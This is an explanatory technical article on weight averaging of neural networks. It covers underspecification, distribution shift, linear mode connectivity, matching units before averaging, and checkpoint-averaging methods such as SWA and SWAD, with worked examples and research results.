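# Weight averaging for out-of-distribution generalization and against model underspecification

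## Why can equally accurate models behave differently on new data?

Weight averaging merges several trained neural networks into one. Each network amounts to a long list of numbers, and each number in the merged network is the mean of the numbers at the same position in the originals. The merged network takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, and it often makes fewer errors than they do on data unlike the training data. Most of the early evidence comes from image classification. Later work covers language models and the systems that train them on human preferences.

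Training the same network several times produces models that score almost the same but can behave very differently when the data change. An engineer must then pick one or find a way to combine them, which is the problem weight averaging addresses.

### Parameters, seeds and ensembles

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest networks have many billions of them. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each possible label. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on a set of labeled examples.

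Most networks now go through two rounds of training. Pretraining uses a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a smaller dataset for a specific task, such as sorting photographs of skin by disease. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so one team may fine-tune the same pretrained network dozens of times with slightly different settings.

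Engineers test a trained network on examples they set aside before training. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. These examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they are in-distribution data. Data from a different source are out-of-distribution, and held-out accuracy does not guarantee accuracy on them.

Training uses random starting values for the parameters, a random order of examples, and random crops of each image. The computer draws all of these from a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks.

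The traditional way to combine several networks is a prediction ensemble, which runs every network on the same input and averages their outputs. Ensembles usually raise accuracy, but running ten networks takes ten times as much compute as running one.

### Two ways in which data change

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change between training and use. In a diversity shift, new sorts of input appear while the rule that links input to label stays the same. For example, an app that learned to name dog breeds from photographs might be given a child's drawing of a poodle. The drawing looks like nothing in the training data, but the correct label is still "poodle". In a correlation shift, the inputs may look familiar while their relation to the label changes. For example, if every training email with the word "invoice" was spam, a filter that relied on the word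 would mark real invoices as spam when the company started to receive them.

The word "invoice" is here a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Ye and colleagues put a number on each shift by looking only at features that do not themselves determine the label. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of a feature value z in the training and the test data. Then

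- diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over the values that occur in only one of the two data sets;
- correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over the values that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either data set. Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for common research benchmarks and found that most have a good deal of one shift and hardly any of the other. A method that looks strong on one benchmark can therefore look useless on another.

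*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two names for whole inputs. Diversity shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, and correlation shift is a change in the distribution of labels given the input. The two versions mostly agree, but an example below shows a case where they differ.

Research on weight averaging often uses two test beds. The first is ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs in a thousand classes, along with five shifted versions of its test set. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and rooms, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified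 them. Networks do worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original even though people can hardly tell the two apart, and Ye and colleagues measured a non-trivial correlation shift between them.

The second test bed is DomainBed, a suite of seven image data sets, each divided into several domains, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The experimenter trains on all but one domain and tests on the one left out. With the PACS data set, for example, the experimenter can train on photographs, art paintings and cartoons and test on sketches (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Two of the seven data sets are artificial variants of handwritten digits, and the other five contain natural variation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on the suite and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat every specialized method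 they tried. That result left room for a technique that merges networks after ordinary training.

### What underspecification means

Two equally good networks can react differently to the same shift because the pipeline that trained them is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this explanation its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A pipeline consists of the data, the type of network and the training procedure. A predictor's risk is its expected loss on the distribution that the training data come from. Of all the predictors that the network could represent, those with near-optimal and practically equal risk form a subset called F*. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of F*.

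Choosing arbitrarily among these models is fine as long as the data stay the same, since they all do equally well. It becomes a problem when the models behave differently outside the training distribution. One of them may behave exactly as its users want, but a pipeline that selects models only by risk has no basis for choosing that one over the others.

A model with two weights can show how this happens. It classifies photographs as cows (+1) or camels (−1) from two features. The first, x₁, is the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel), and the second, x₂, is the background (+1 for a pasture, −1 for a desert). The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training photographs, every cow stands in a pasture and every camel in a desert, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and any weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly. Here are three such pairs.

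| Weights (shape, background) | Cow in a pasture | Camel in a desert | Cow in a desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 and 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| ½ and ½ | +1 | −1 | 0 |

More photographs of the same kind, no matter how many, would not separate the three rows. On the cow in the desert, the pair in the first row gives the right answer, the pair in the second gives a confident wrong answer, and the pair in the third gives no answer.

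The pair of weights that training returns depends on their initial values. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its feature. Since the two features are equal in every training example, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. This difference is exactly the program's output for the new photograph of a cow in a desert, so that output is a random number set by the seed before training begins.

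The two definitions of shift classify this example differently. It is a diversity shift in the sense of Ramé and colleagues, because a cow in a desert is new as a whole input and shape still determines the label. Ye and colleagues' definition makes it a correlation shift, because the background, taken alone, is an old feature that no longer predicts the label. Labeling a benchmark "correlation shift" therefore does not settle whether averaging can help there, which also depends on whether the training data contained a better rule that some of the networks could have learned.

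D'Amour and colleagues found a similar real case in medical genetics. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a linear model can use one in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant from every cluster of such variants. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

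Even a small, correct model can be underspecified. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. A rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day. However, the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5 percent with the second. In a simulation of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues found parameters that fitted the early data identically but produced peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

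### When the training data favor the shortcut

Some failures on new data have a cause other than underspecification. Before 2020, the usual explanation was what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. In this case, the spurious feature carries information that the proper features lack, so the best possible in-distribution predictor has to use it. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgment could rest on information that photographs don't show. A predictor that ignored the ink would therefore have scored worse on held-out data. But doctors would not yet have marked the lesions in a clinic where the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis.

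The cow example becomes this kind of case if fog hides the animal in one training photograph in ten, so that x₁ is 0 there while the background still matches the label. The weights must now add up to 1 to fit the clear photographs, and w₂ alone must equal 1 to fit the foggy ones. The only solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Every seed leads to it, so every copy of the program mistakes the cow in the desert for a camel.

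Structural failure and underspecification call for different remedies. In a structural failure the copies are identical, so combining them can't help, and the fix requires different data or a different objective. In underspecification the data don't determine which model training produces, so the copies differ. Some may already be right on new data, and a remedy need not reduce in-distribution accuracy. In experiments, a structural failure lowers the accuracy of all copies on new data, while underspecification makes their accuracy vary.

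### Same pipeline, different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues built their experiments on that difference. They trained a network many times with an identical pipeline, changing only the seed or some equally minor choice, and first confirmed that all the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which probe properties that held-out accuracy does not measure. Some tests compared subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data from a shifted source, or altered single inputs and recorded whether the output changed. Widely varying results across copies suggested underspecification, especially if a copy's held-out accuracy did not predict its stress-test results. The method can only underestimate the problem, because copies that differ only in the seed cover a small part of F*.

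The first case study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained from scratch on ImageNet. Their mean held-out accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 such copies would differ by about ten points on pixelated images and about half a point on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably correlate with accuracy on corrupted ones.

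A second group of 30 networks is more relevant to weight averaging because it resembles the networks that engineers later average. All 30 started from one large network pretrained on 300 million images and differed only in their fine-tuning. They reached 86.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The deviation was 0.5 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 points under an extreme change of contrast. Even where the deviation was small, the networks often disagreed about individual images. Two networks from the group gave different labels to 6.4 percent of the ImageNet test images and 25.3 percent of the ObjectNet images. The strong shared starting point had raised accuracy on all the tests, but it had not made the networks agree on unfamiliar images.

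The stakes of this variation are clearer in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed only in the random values used at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities on four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital using the new camera could not have foreseen this from the usual validation report.

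In their language study, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All the models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They then measured how closely each model's choices followed the share of women in the occupation mentioned, a stereotype that nothing in the sentences justified using. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so some of the difference was already present before fine-tuning. Averaging fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model cannot remove that part. Text classifiers with equal scores can also follow different rules, and the reward models that score a language model's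 answers can be underspecified in the same way.

### The problem in 2026

Pretrained models have grown enormously since that work, but a speech-recognition experiment from September 2026 suggests that the scatter persists. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a model with about two billion parameters in its language component on 460 hours of clean read English. Six runs started from identical parameters and differed only in the seed, which could affect little more than the order of the recordings and which connections were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the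 highest error on Common Voice.

The gap is large for such a small cause, but six runs of one type of model are too few to show how common such gaps are. Across three seeds of a larger model from the same family, the spread was 2.66 points on Common Voice and 0.06 on the held-out recordings. More varied training data also reduced, but did not eliminate, the seed's effect on the difference in error rates between demographic groups, which was the main interest of Ginjala and colleagues.

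The pretraining seed can matter even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines that join cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the test mixed the two regions. The models' final pretraining losses were within a 5 percent range, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and 216 of them did not score clearly above the failure level. Choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped, because only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized well. The fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect,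 except for models near the borderline.

This is an artificial world, and the models are tiny. Yang and Park saw a milder version of the effect in real language models, the Pythia family. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides versions of these models pretrained with ten different random seeds at each of five sizes. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the ten versions with 410 million parameters correctly answered between 30 and 54 percent of questions that required combining two of those facts.

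Some evidence suggests that scale helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more similar again, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. Models that make similar predictions on average text could also still behave differently on unusual inputs, where D'Amour and colleagues found that their large pretrained image classifiers disagreed.

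### Picking one candidate or combining them

Held-out accuracy cannot show which candidate will do best on new data, because all the candidates score equally on it. Labeled data from the new source could, but often nobody has them in advance, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this lack as a central difficulty of the field. A candidate may also do best on one stress test by luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small disturbance changes the output. Across seeds, the correlation between results on two test sets was at least 0.966 for networks that read handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for networks trained on a data set called Mars Frost.

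Another remedy, which D'Amour and colleagues favor, is to narrow F* by adding requirements. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, did this with the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Two types of model trained on these records implied quite different relations between cancer stage and survival, and both sometimes predicted a higher chance of survival at a more advanced stage. The researchers asked clinicians which relations should run in one direction only, built the answers into training as constraints, and lost no predictive performance. The approach works where experts can state what they require, but it is much harder to write down what a photograph classifier should ignore.

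Combining the candidate models makes the outcome less arbitrary and needs no extra labels or expert rules. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small networks for each of five financial data sets, and the networks for each data set differed only in their initial parameters. Explanations of similarly accurate networks often attributed the same decision to different features, which is a problem if a bank has to explain a refused loan. Explanations were far more consistent between ensembles of these networks. However, if most of the networks rely on the wrong feature, their average will be consistent but still wrong.

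For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues doubted that averaging was the right answer to underspecification. They combined the predictions of their 50 ImageNet classifiers into ensembles and compared these with the best single member on each test. On clean images, an ensemble needed only a few members to beat the best one. It needed more on stress tests where the members differed more, and on pixelated images even all 50 together did worse than the best one.

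The cow example supports both sides. The correct output for the cow in the desert is +1. The program that uses only shape has a squared error of 0 there, and the program that uses only background has a squared error of 4, so choosing between them at random gives an average squared error of 2. The mean of their outputs is 0, which has a squared error of 1. Averaging is therefore better than choosing at random but worse than choosing the shape program. The comparison with the best single member assumes that we can identify that member, and D'Amour and colleagues identified theirs by its score on the stress test itself.

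Weight averaging combines the networks at an earlier point than a prediction ensemble does. Write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be the parameters of n trained networks with the same architecture. A prediction ensemble computes

(f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θₙ)) / n,

which takes n runs for every input. Weight averaging computes

f(x, (θ₁ + … + θₙ) / n),

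a single run of a single network. Some versions use a weighted mean instead. In the two-parameter program the formulas give the same result, because its output is linear in the weights: the average of the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), the third row of the table. A deep network is far from linear in its parameters, and nothing in its construction guarantees that the mean of two good parameter lists is any good at all. If it is, an engineer can have most of the benefit of an ensemble at the running cost of one network. It then remains to find out on which kinds of new data such a combination of candidates beats picking one of them.

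## Why can separately fine-tuned networks be averaged at all?

Averaging the parameters of two trained networks usually fails. Two image classifiers trained from separate random initializations may both be accurate, yet the average of their parameters often does no better than guessing. This happens because deep networks are nonlinear and because a huge number of different parameter settings produce exactly the same function. Networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point mostly avoid both problems, as long as fine-tuning does not move them too far apart.

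### How an average goes wrong

A hidden unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer, which weights it again. The most common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough to compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The first unit has input and output weights of 1 and handles positive inputs. The second has input and output weights of −1 and handles negative inputs. Swapping the units changes the list of parameters but not the function, because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. The table shows the results of averaging the network with its swapped copy, and of averaging two slightly inaccurate versions whose units are in the same order.

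| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output for x > 0 | Output for x < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x | x |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x | x |
| Average of these two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version A | 1.1, −0.9 | 1, −1 | 1.1x | 0.9x |
| Version B | 0.9, −1.1 | 1, −1 | 0.9x | 1.1x |
| Average of A and B | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x | x |

The first average combines two perfect networks into one that returns zero for every input, while the second produces a perfect network from two flawed ones because their opposite errors cancel.

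A layer of n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent orderings of a ResNet-50 at 10 to the power 55,109, so two runs from different random starts have practically no chance of arriving at the same order.

Even when two networks' hidden units are in the same order, averaging their weights can change the function they compute. A ReLU unit with input weight 2 and output weight ½ returns x for positive x, and so does one with input weight ½ and output weight 2. If we average the two units, both weights are 1.25 and the result is about 1.56x.

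Such errors shrink quickly when the networks are close together. Let θ̄ be the mean of the parameter lists θ₁, …, θₙ. For a smooth network and small distances,

f(x, θᵢ) ≈ f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄) · (θᵢ − θ̄),

where ∇f holds the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. Averaging both sides over the n networks gives the prediction ensemble on the left. On the right, the deviations θᵢ − θ̄ sum to zero, so only f(x, θ̄) remains, which is the output of the weight average. Ramé and colleagues show that the remaining gap between the two is of the order of the squared distance between the networks and their mean. Halving the distances therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter.

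### Barriers and basins

To find out whether two networks are close enough in practice, researchers test the networks that lie between them. The interpolation path between parameter lists θ_A and θ_B is the straight line

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1.

The plain average is the midpoint, λ = ½. With L(θ) for the loss, the loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds the straight line between the two end values:

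B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) defines the barrier this way. Other papers subtract the plain mean of the two networks' losses, which gives the same result when those losses are equal. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero.

The small networks in the table show both outcomes when the loss is the mean squared error on the inputs 1 and −1. On the path from the original to its swapped copy, the network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so the loss rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and the barrier is 1. Between versions A and B, the loss is 0.01 at both ends and 0 in the middle, so the barrier is 0.

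A barrier of zero guarantees only that the averaged network does no worse than its members do on average, and only on the data used to measure the barrier. The path must also be straight, because the mean of two networks lies on the straight line between them. Earlier researchers had joined independently trained networks by curved paths of low loss, which don't help with averaging.

With more than two networks, the mean can lie off all the lines that join pairs of them, so the relevant notion is a basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) defines a basin as a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Inside the region, the loss must differ from its mean by at most a small ε on average. Just outside, the loss must exceed that mean by at least 2ε on average, whether one leaves the region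 by adding random noise or by continuing along a line through two of its points.

### How much training do the networks have to share?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much shared training it takes to remove the barrier in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different orders of examples and different random changes to the images. They then tested 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the copies' final weights. They counted the pair as connected if the error along the line stayed less than two percentage points above the two copies' mean error.

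With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial parameters. This was enough to connect copies of a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, but for all the larger networks, the error of networks interpolated between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, copies of a ResNet-20 were connected if they shared the first 3 percent of training, and copies of a VGG-16 if they shared the first 1.5 percent. On ImageNet, judged by test error, copies of a ResNet-50 had to share the first 20 percent, and copies of an Inception-v3 the first 16 percent.

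Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which could by itself have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The result therefore depends on the state of the network at the split, and early training seems to determine which region the rest of training will end in.

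In these experiments the task stayed the same after the split, whereas fine-tuning usually involves new data and new labels. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang tested that case by fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four tasks (photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays) and training other copies on the same tasks from random parameters. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than either. There were clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, and these were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random parameters.

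The fine-tuned pairs also met the definition of a basin. For photographs, the mean test error in the basin was 21.1 percent, and the error typically deviated from this mean by at most 0.38 points. Neyshabur and colleagues extended the lines past the two networks and found that both lay near the edge of the basin. The average of their weights lies further inside, which may be why it sometimes does better than either network.

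Fine-tuned networks can be averaged partly because they are close together in parameter space. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart, while two trained from scratch were 822 apart. But distance can't fully explain it, because on chest X-rays the figures were 200 and 255, and the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier between them. Fine-tuned networks also had more similar features. On an index where 1 means the same features, the early layers of two networks fine-tuned on X-rays scored up to 0.82, while those of networks trained from scratch stayed below 0.01. Pretraining has already determined what each unit does, and fine-tuning appears to adjust these roles without replacing them.

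Networks in the same basin still make some different errors, however, which averaging could correct. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks made 3,165 errors in common and 1,203 that only one of them made. Even different training data did not necessarily create a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues took pairs of networks fine-tuned on different types of image, such as clip art and photographs, and tested points on the line between their weights on one of the two types. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line.

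### What keeps fine-tuned networks averageable

Runs that share a pretrained network can still start from different weights. The network's last layer, the classifier, rarely fits the labels of the new task, so engineers replace it, and each run may draw its own random values for the new layer. One solution is linear probing, which trains only the new classifier while the rest of the network stays frozen. Every run then starts from the result. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used linear probing for most of their experiments in *Model soups*. They saw similar trends when they built the classifier directly from the class names, which they could do for networks pretrained on captioned images.

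To see what happens without these precautions, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned 20 networks on three of the four image styles in the OfficeHome data set and tested them on the fourth, art. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Classifier start | Training settings | Weight average | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Separate | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 |

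Separate classifiers made the networks more varied, which helped the prediction ensemble but hurt the weight average. The weight average with separate classifiers still beat a single network chosen by held-out accuracy, which scored 62.9 percent. With fewer than ten networks, though, the average sometimes did worse than the individual networks it combined.

The shared classifier does not seem to need to come from linear probing. Over five DomainBed data sets, replacing a shared random classifier with a linearly probed one raised the accuracy of the weight average of 60 networks from 67.1 to 68.0 percent, but it also raised that of a single network from 64.6 to 65.6 percent, so the gain from averaging stayed about the same.

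Extreme settings did far more harm than mild ones. The mild settings used learning rates (the size of the training steps) between 0.00001 and 0.00005. The extreme settings used rates up to about 0.0003 and also varied the batch size and the penalty on large weights much more. Some of the networks trained with extreme settings were individually poor, so the ensemble lost 1.8 points. The weight average lost 10.7 points, so most of its drop came from the averaging.

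To show the effect of the learning rate, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP twice on ImageNet and computed the error over the plane through the starting point and the two fine-tuned networks. With a learning rate of 0.00003, the error formed a single bowl, both on ImageNet and on its five shifted test sets, and none of the three networks lay at the lowest point. With a rate ten times larger, the error rose between the two fine-tuned networks. A rate of 0.0001 was already too high. These rates apply to one network and one optimizer, AdamW. With plain gradient descent, the researchers needed a rate of 0.1.

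Very small steps keep the networks safe to average but bring little benefit. Wortsman and colleagues found that at low learning rates, weight averages and ensembles performed alike, and both did worse than at moderate rates. Ramé and colleagues found that two networks differed more in their predictions when their learning rates were further apart, but when the rates were too far apart, the weight average no longer behaved like an ensemble. The best settings therefore let the networks differ as much as possible without leaving the basin.

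A search over settings can easily exceed that limit. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 32 times to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. The best single network scored 92.2 percent, while the network made by averaging the weights of all 32 scored 50.8 percent, which is about chance. Some of the networks may have failed on their own at these learning rates, but a plain average still includes them.

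Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*. They averaged groups of image networks that came from one pretrained network and differed in a single setting. Averaging over seeds improved accuracy in some cases, while averaging over other settings almost always reduced it. The learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.003, which may partly explain these results. Networks that share a starting point and use sensible settings are likely to end up in a single basin, but this is not guaranteed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports text classifiers that ended up in a few separate basins despite starting from the same pretrained model.

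### Matching units instead of sharing a start

If the order of the units is the main obstacle, an engineer could put the units of one network into the order of the other before averaging. In the ReLU example, this means swapping the two units back. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa proposed three ways to find the right order in large networks:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike.
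- Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the order that brings the two parameter lists closest together, one layer at a time, and takes seconds to a few minutes.
- The third method searches for the order by training, with the loss of the midpoint as its target. It gave the best results but needs far more computation.

Ainsworth and colleagues used such methods to join two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10 without a barrier, which nobody had done before. On ImageNet, a barrier remained. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, so the methods' success depends on the kind of solution ordinary training finds.

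The CIFAR-10 result also depended on very wide networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that the original method worked only at 16 to 32 times the usual width and with one type of normalization. In their own tests at one and two times the usual width, large barriers remained after matching. At 16 times the width, moving a tenth of the way toward the matched partner raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average, but accuracy fell again further along the line, so the midpoint was not the best place to average. Width may explain much of the success that researchers had credited to matching, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that widening the networks, without any reordering, eventually let their averages perform as well as the original networks.

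Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can be changed in other ways besides reordering without altering the function they compute. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses these changes to shrink the loss barrier, sometimes to zero. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts.

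Most of this work joins two networks at a time. The original procedure for joining more than two matches each network to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean need not lie in any basin while the networks are still unmatched. It proposes instead merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

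Falk and colleagues tried the original kind of matching on vision transformers fine-tuned from ten different pretrained networks. The averages classified at most 1 percent of images correctly on a 100-class task, no better than guessing. The architecture, the number of networks or a barrier at the midpoint could each explain the failure, and Falk and colleagues did not separate these causes. For networks of this kind, a shared pretrained start is still a much more dependable way to get a usable average.

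## What can be gained from a single fine-tuning run?

Many engineers have only one fine-tuned network, because each further run takes about as much compute as the first. But even one run produces several sets of parameters that share a starting point, because the engineer can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. The engineer usually still has the pretrained network too. Averaging the parameters of these networks often raises accuracy on new data by a few points and takes almost no extra compute.

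### Averaging checkpoints along the run

In ordinary training, the learning rate usually falls close to zero toward the end, so the network settles at one point. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, kept the rate high instead and averaged the points that the network passed through. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), works as follows:

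1. Train normally for about three quarters of the usual time.
2. Continue with a fairly high constant learning rate, or with one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
3. After each pass through the training data, or whenever the rate reaches its lowest value, add the current weights to a running mean.
4. If the network uses batch normalization, run the training data through the averaged network once. Batch normalization rescales signals inside the network using stored statistics, which don't yet exist for the averaged weights.

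At a high learning rate, the network moves around the edge of a region of good solutions without reaching the middle. Izmailov and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, without ever lowering the rate. Individual checkpoints reached about 65 percent accuracy, but averaging those from the second half of training raised it to 81.7 percent. The same type of network reached 80.8 percent with conventional training, which took two thirds as long.

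SWA gave modest gains over conventional training. On CIFAR-100, with equal training time, it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points across three types of network. On ImageNet, ten more epochs with SWA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, but the baseline was not trained for those extra epochs. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

An exponential moving average gives recent checkpoints more weight than old ones. With θₜ for the network's parameters after step t and μₜ for the average, the update is

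μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ,

where β is slightly below 1. A checkpoint that is k steps old has a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ. With β = 0.999, for example, the last 1,000 steps carry about 63 percent of the total weight. Izmailov and colleagues found that in a run with a falling learning rate, this average performed about as well as the final network. On the image styles of PACS, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, measured 85.5 percent with it and 85.3 percent without it on the style left out of training, which is not a significant difference.

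A simple moving average, which weights all checkpoints equally, works better on DomainBed. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, started it soon after the beginning of fine-tuning, at step t₀, and included every step from then on:

θ̂ₜ = (θₜ₀ + … + θₜ) / (t − t₀ + 1).

An early start makes sense only because the network is pretrained and its first checkpoints are already usable.

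This average also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Arpit and colleagues tested this on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs from four locations. During each run, they repeatedly measured held-out accuracy and accuracy at the location left out of training. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across locations in ordinary runs, and from 0.52 to 0.90 with averaging. The improvement applies to checkpoints within one run, and held-out accuracy remained a poor guide to which of several independent runs would do best at the left-out location.

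### Choosing when to start and stop

SWA typically averages fewer than ten checkpoints from a fixed part of the run. Cha and colleagues argued that so few checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the middle of a region with millions of dimensions. They also noted that a network can start to overfit after a few passes over a small data set, so a fixed schedule may include overfitted checkpoints. Their method, SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), averages the weights after every training step within a window that depends on the held-out loss.

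Let V(i) be the held-out loss at the i-th check. The rule for the window is:

- Start at the first check s where V(s) is the lowest of the Nₛ values V(s), …, V(s + Nₛ − 1).
- Stop at the first check e where all of the Nₑ values V(e), …, V(e + Nₑ − 1) are above r · V(s).

Cha and colleagues used Nₛ = 3, Nₑ = 6 and, for most data sets, r = 1.3. Suppose the held-out loss is 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.41 at the first five checks and then slowly rises. Averaging starts at the third check, because neither of the next two losses is below 0.40. It stops when the loss rises above 0.52 and stays there for six checks.

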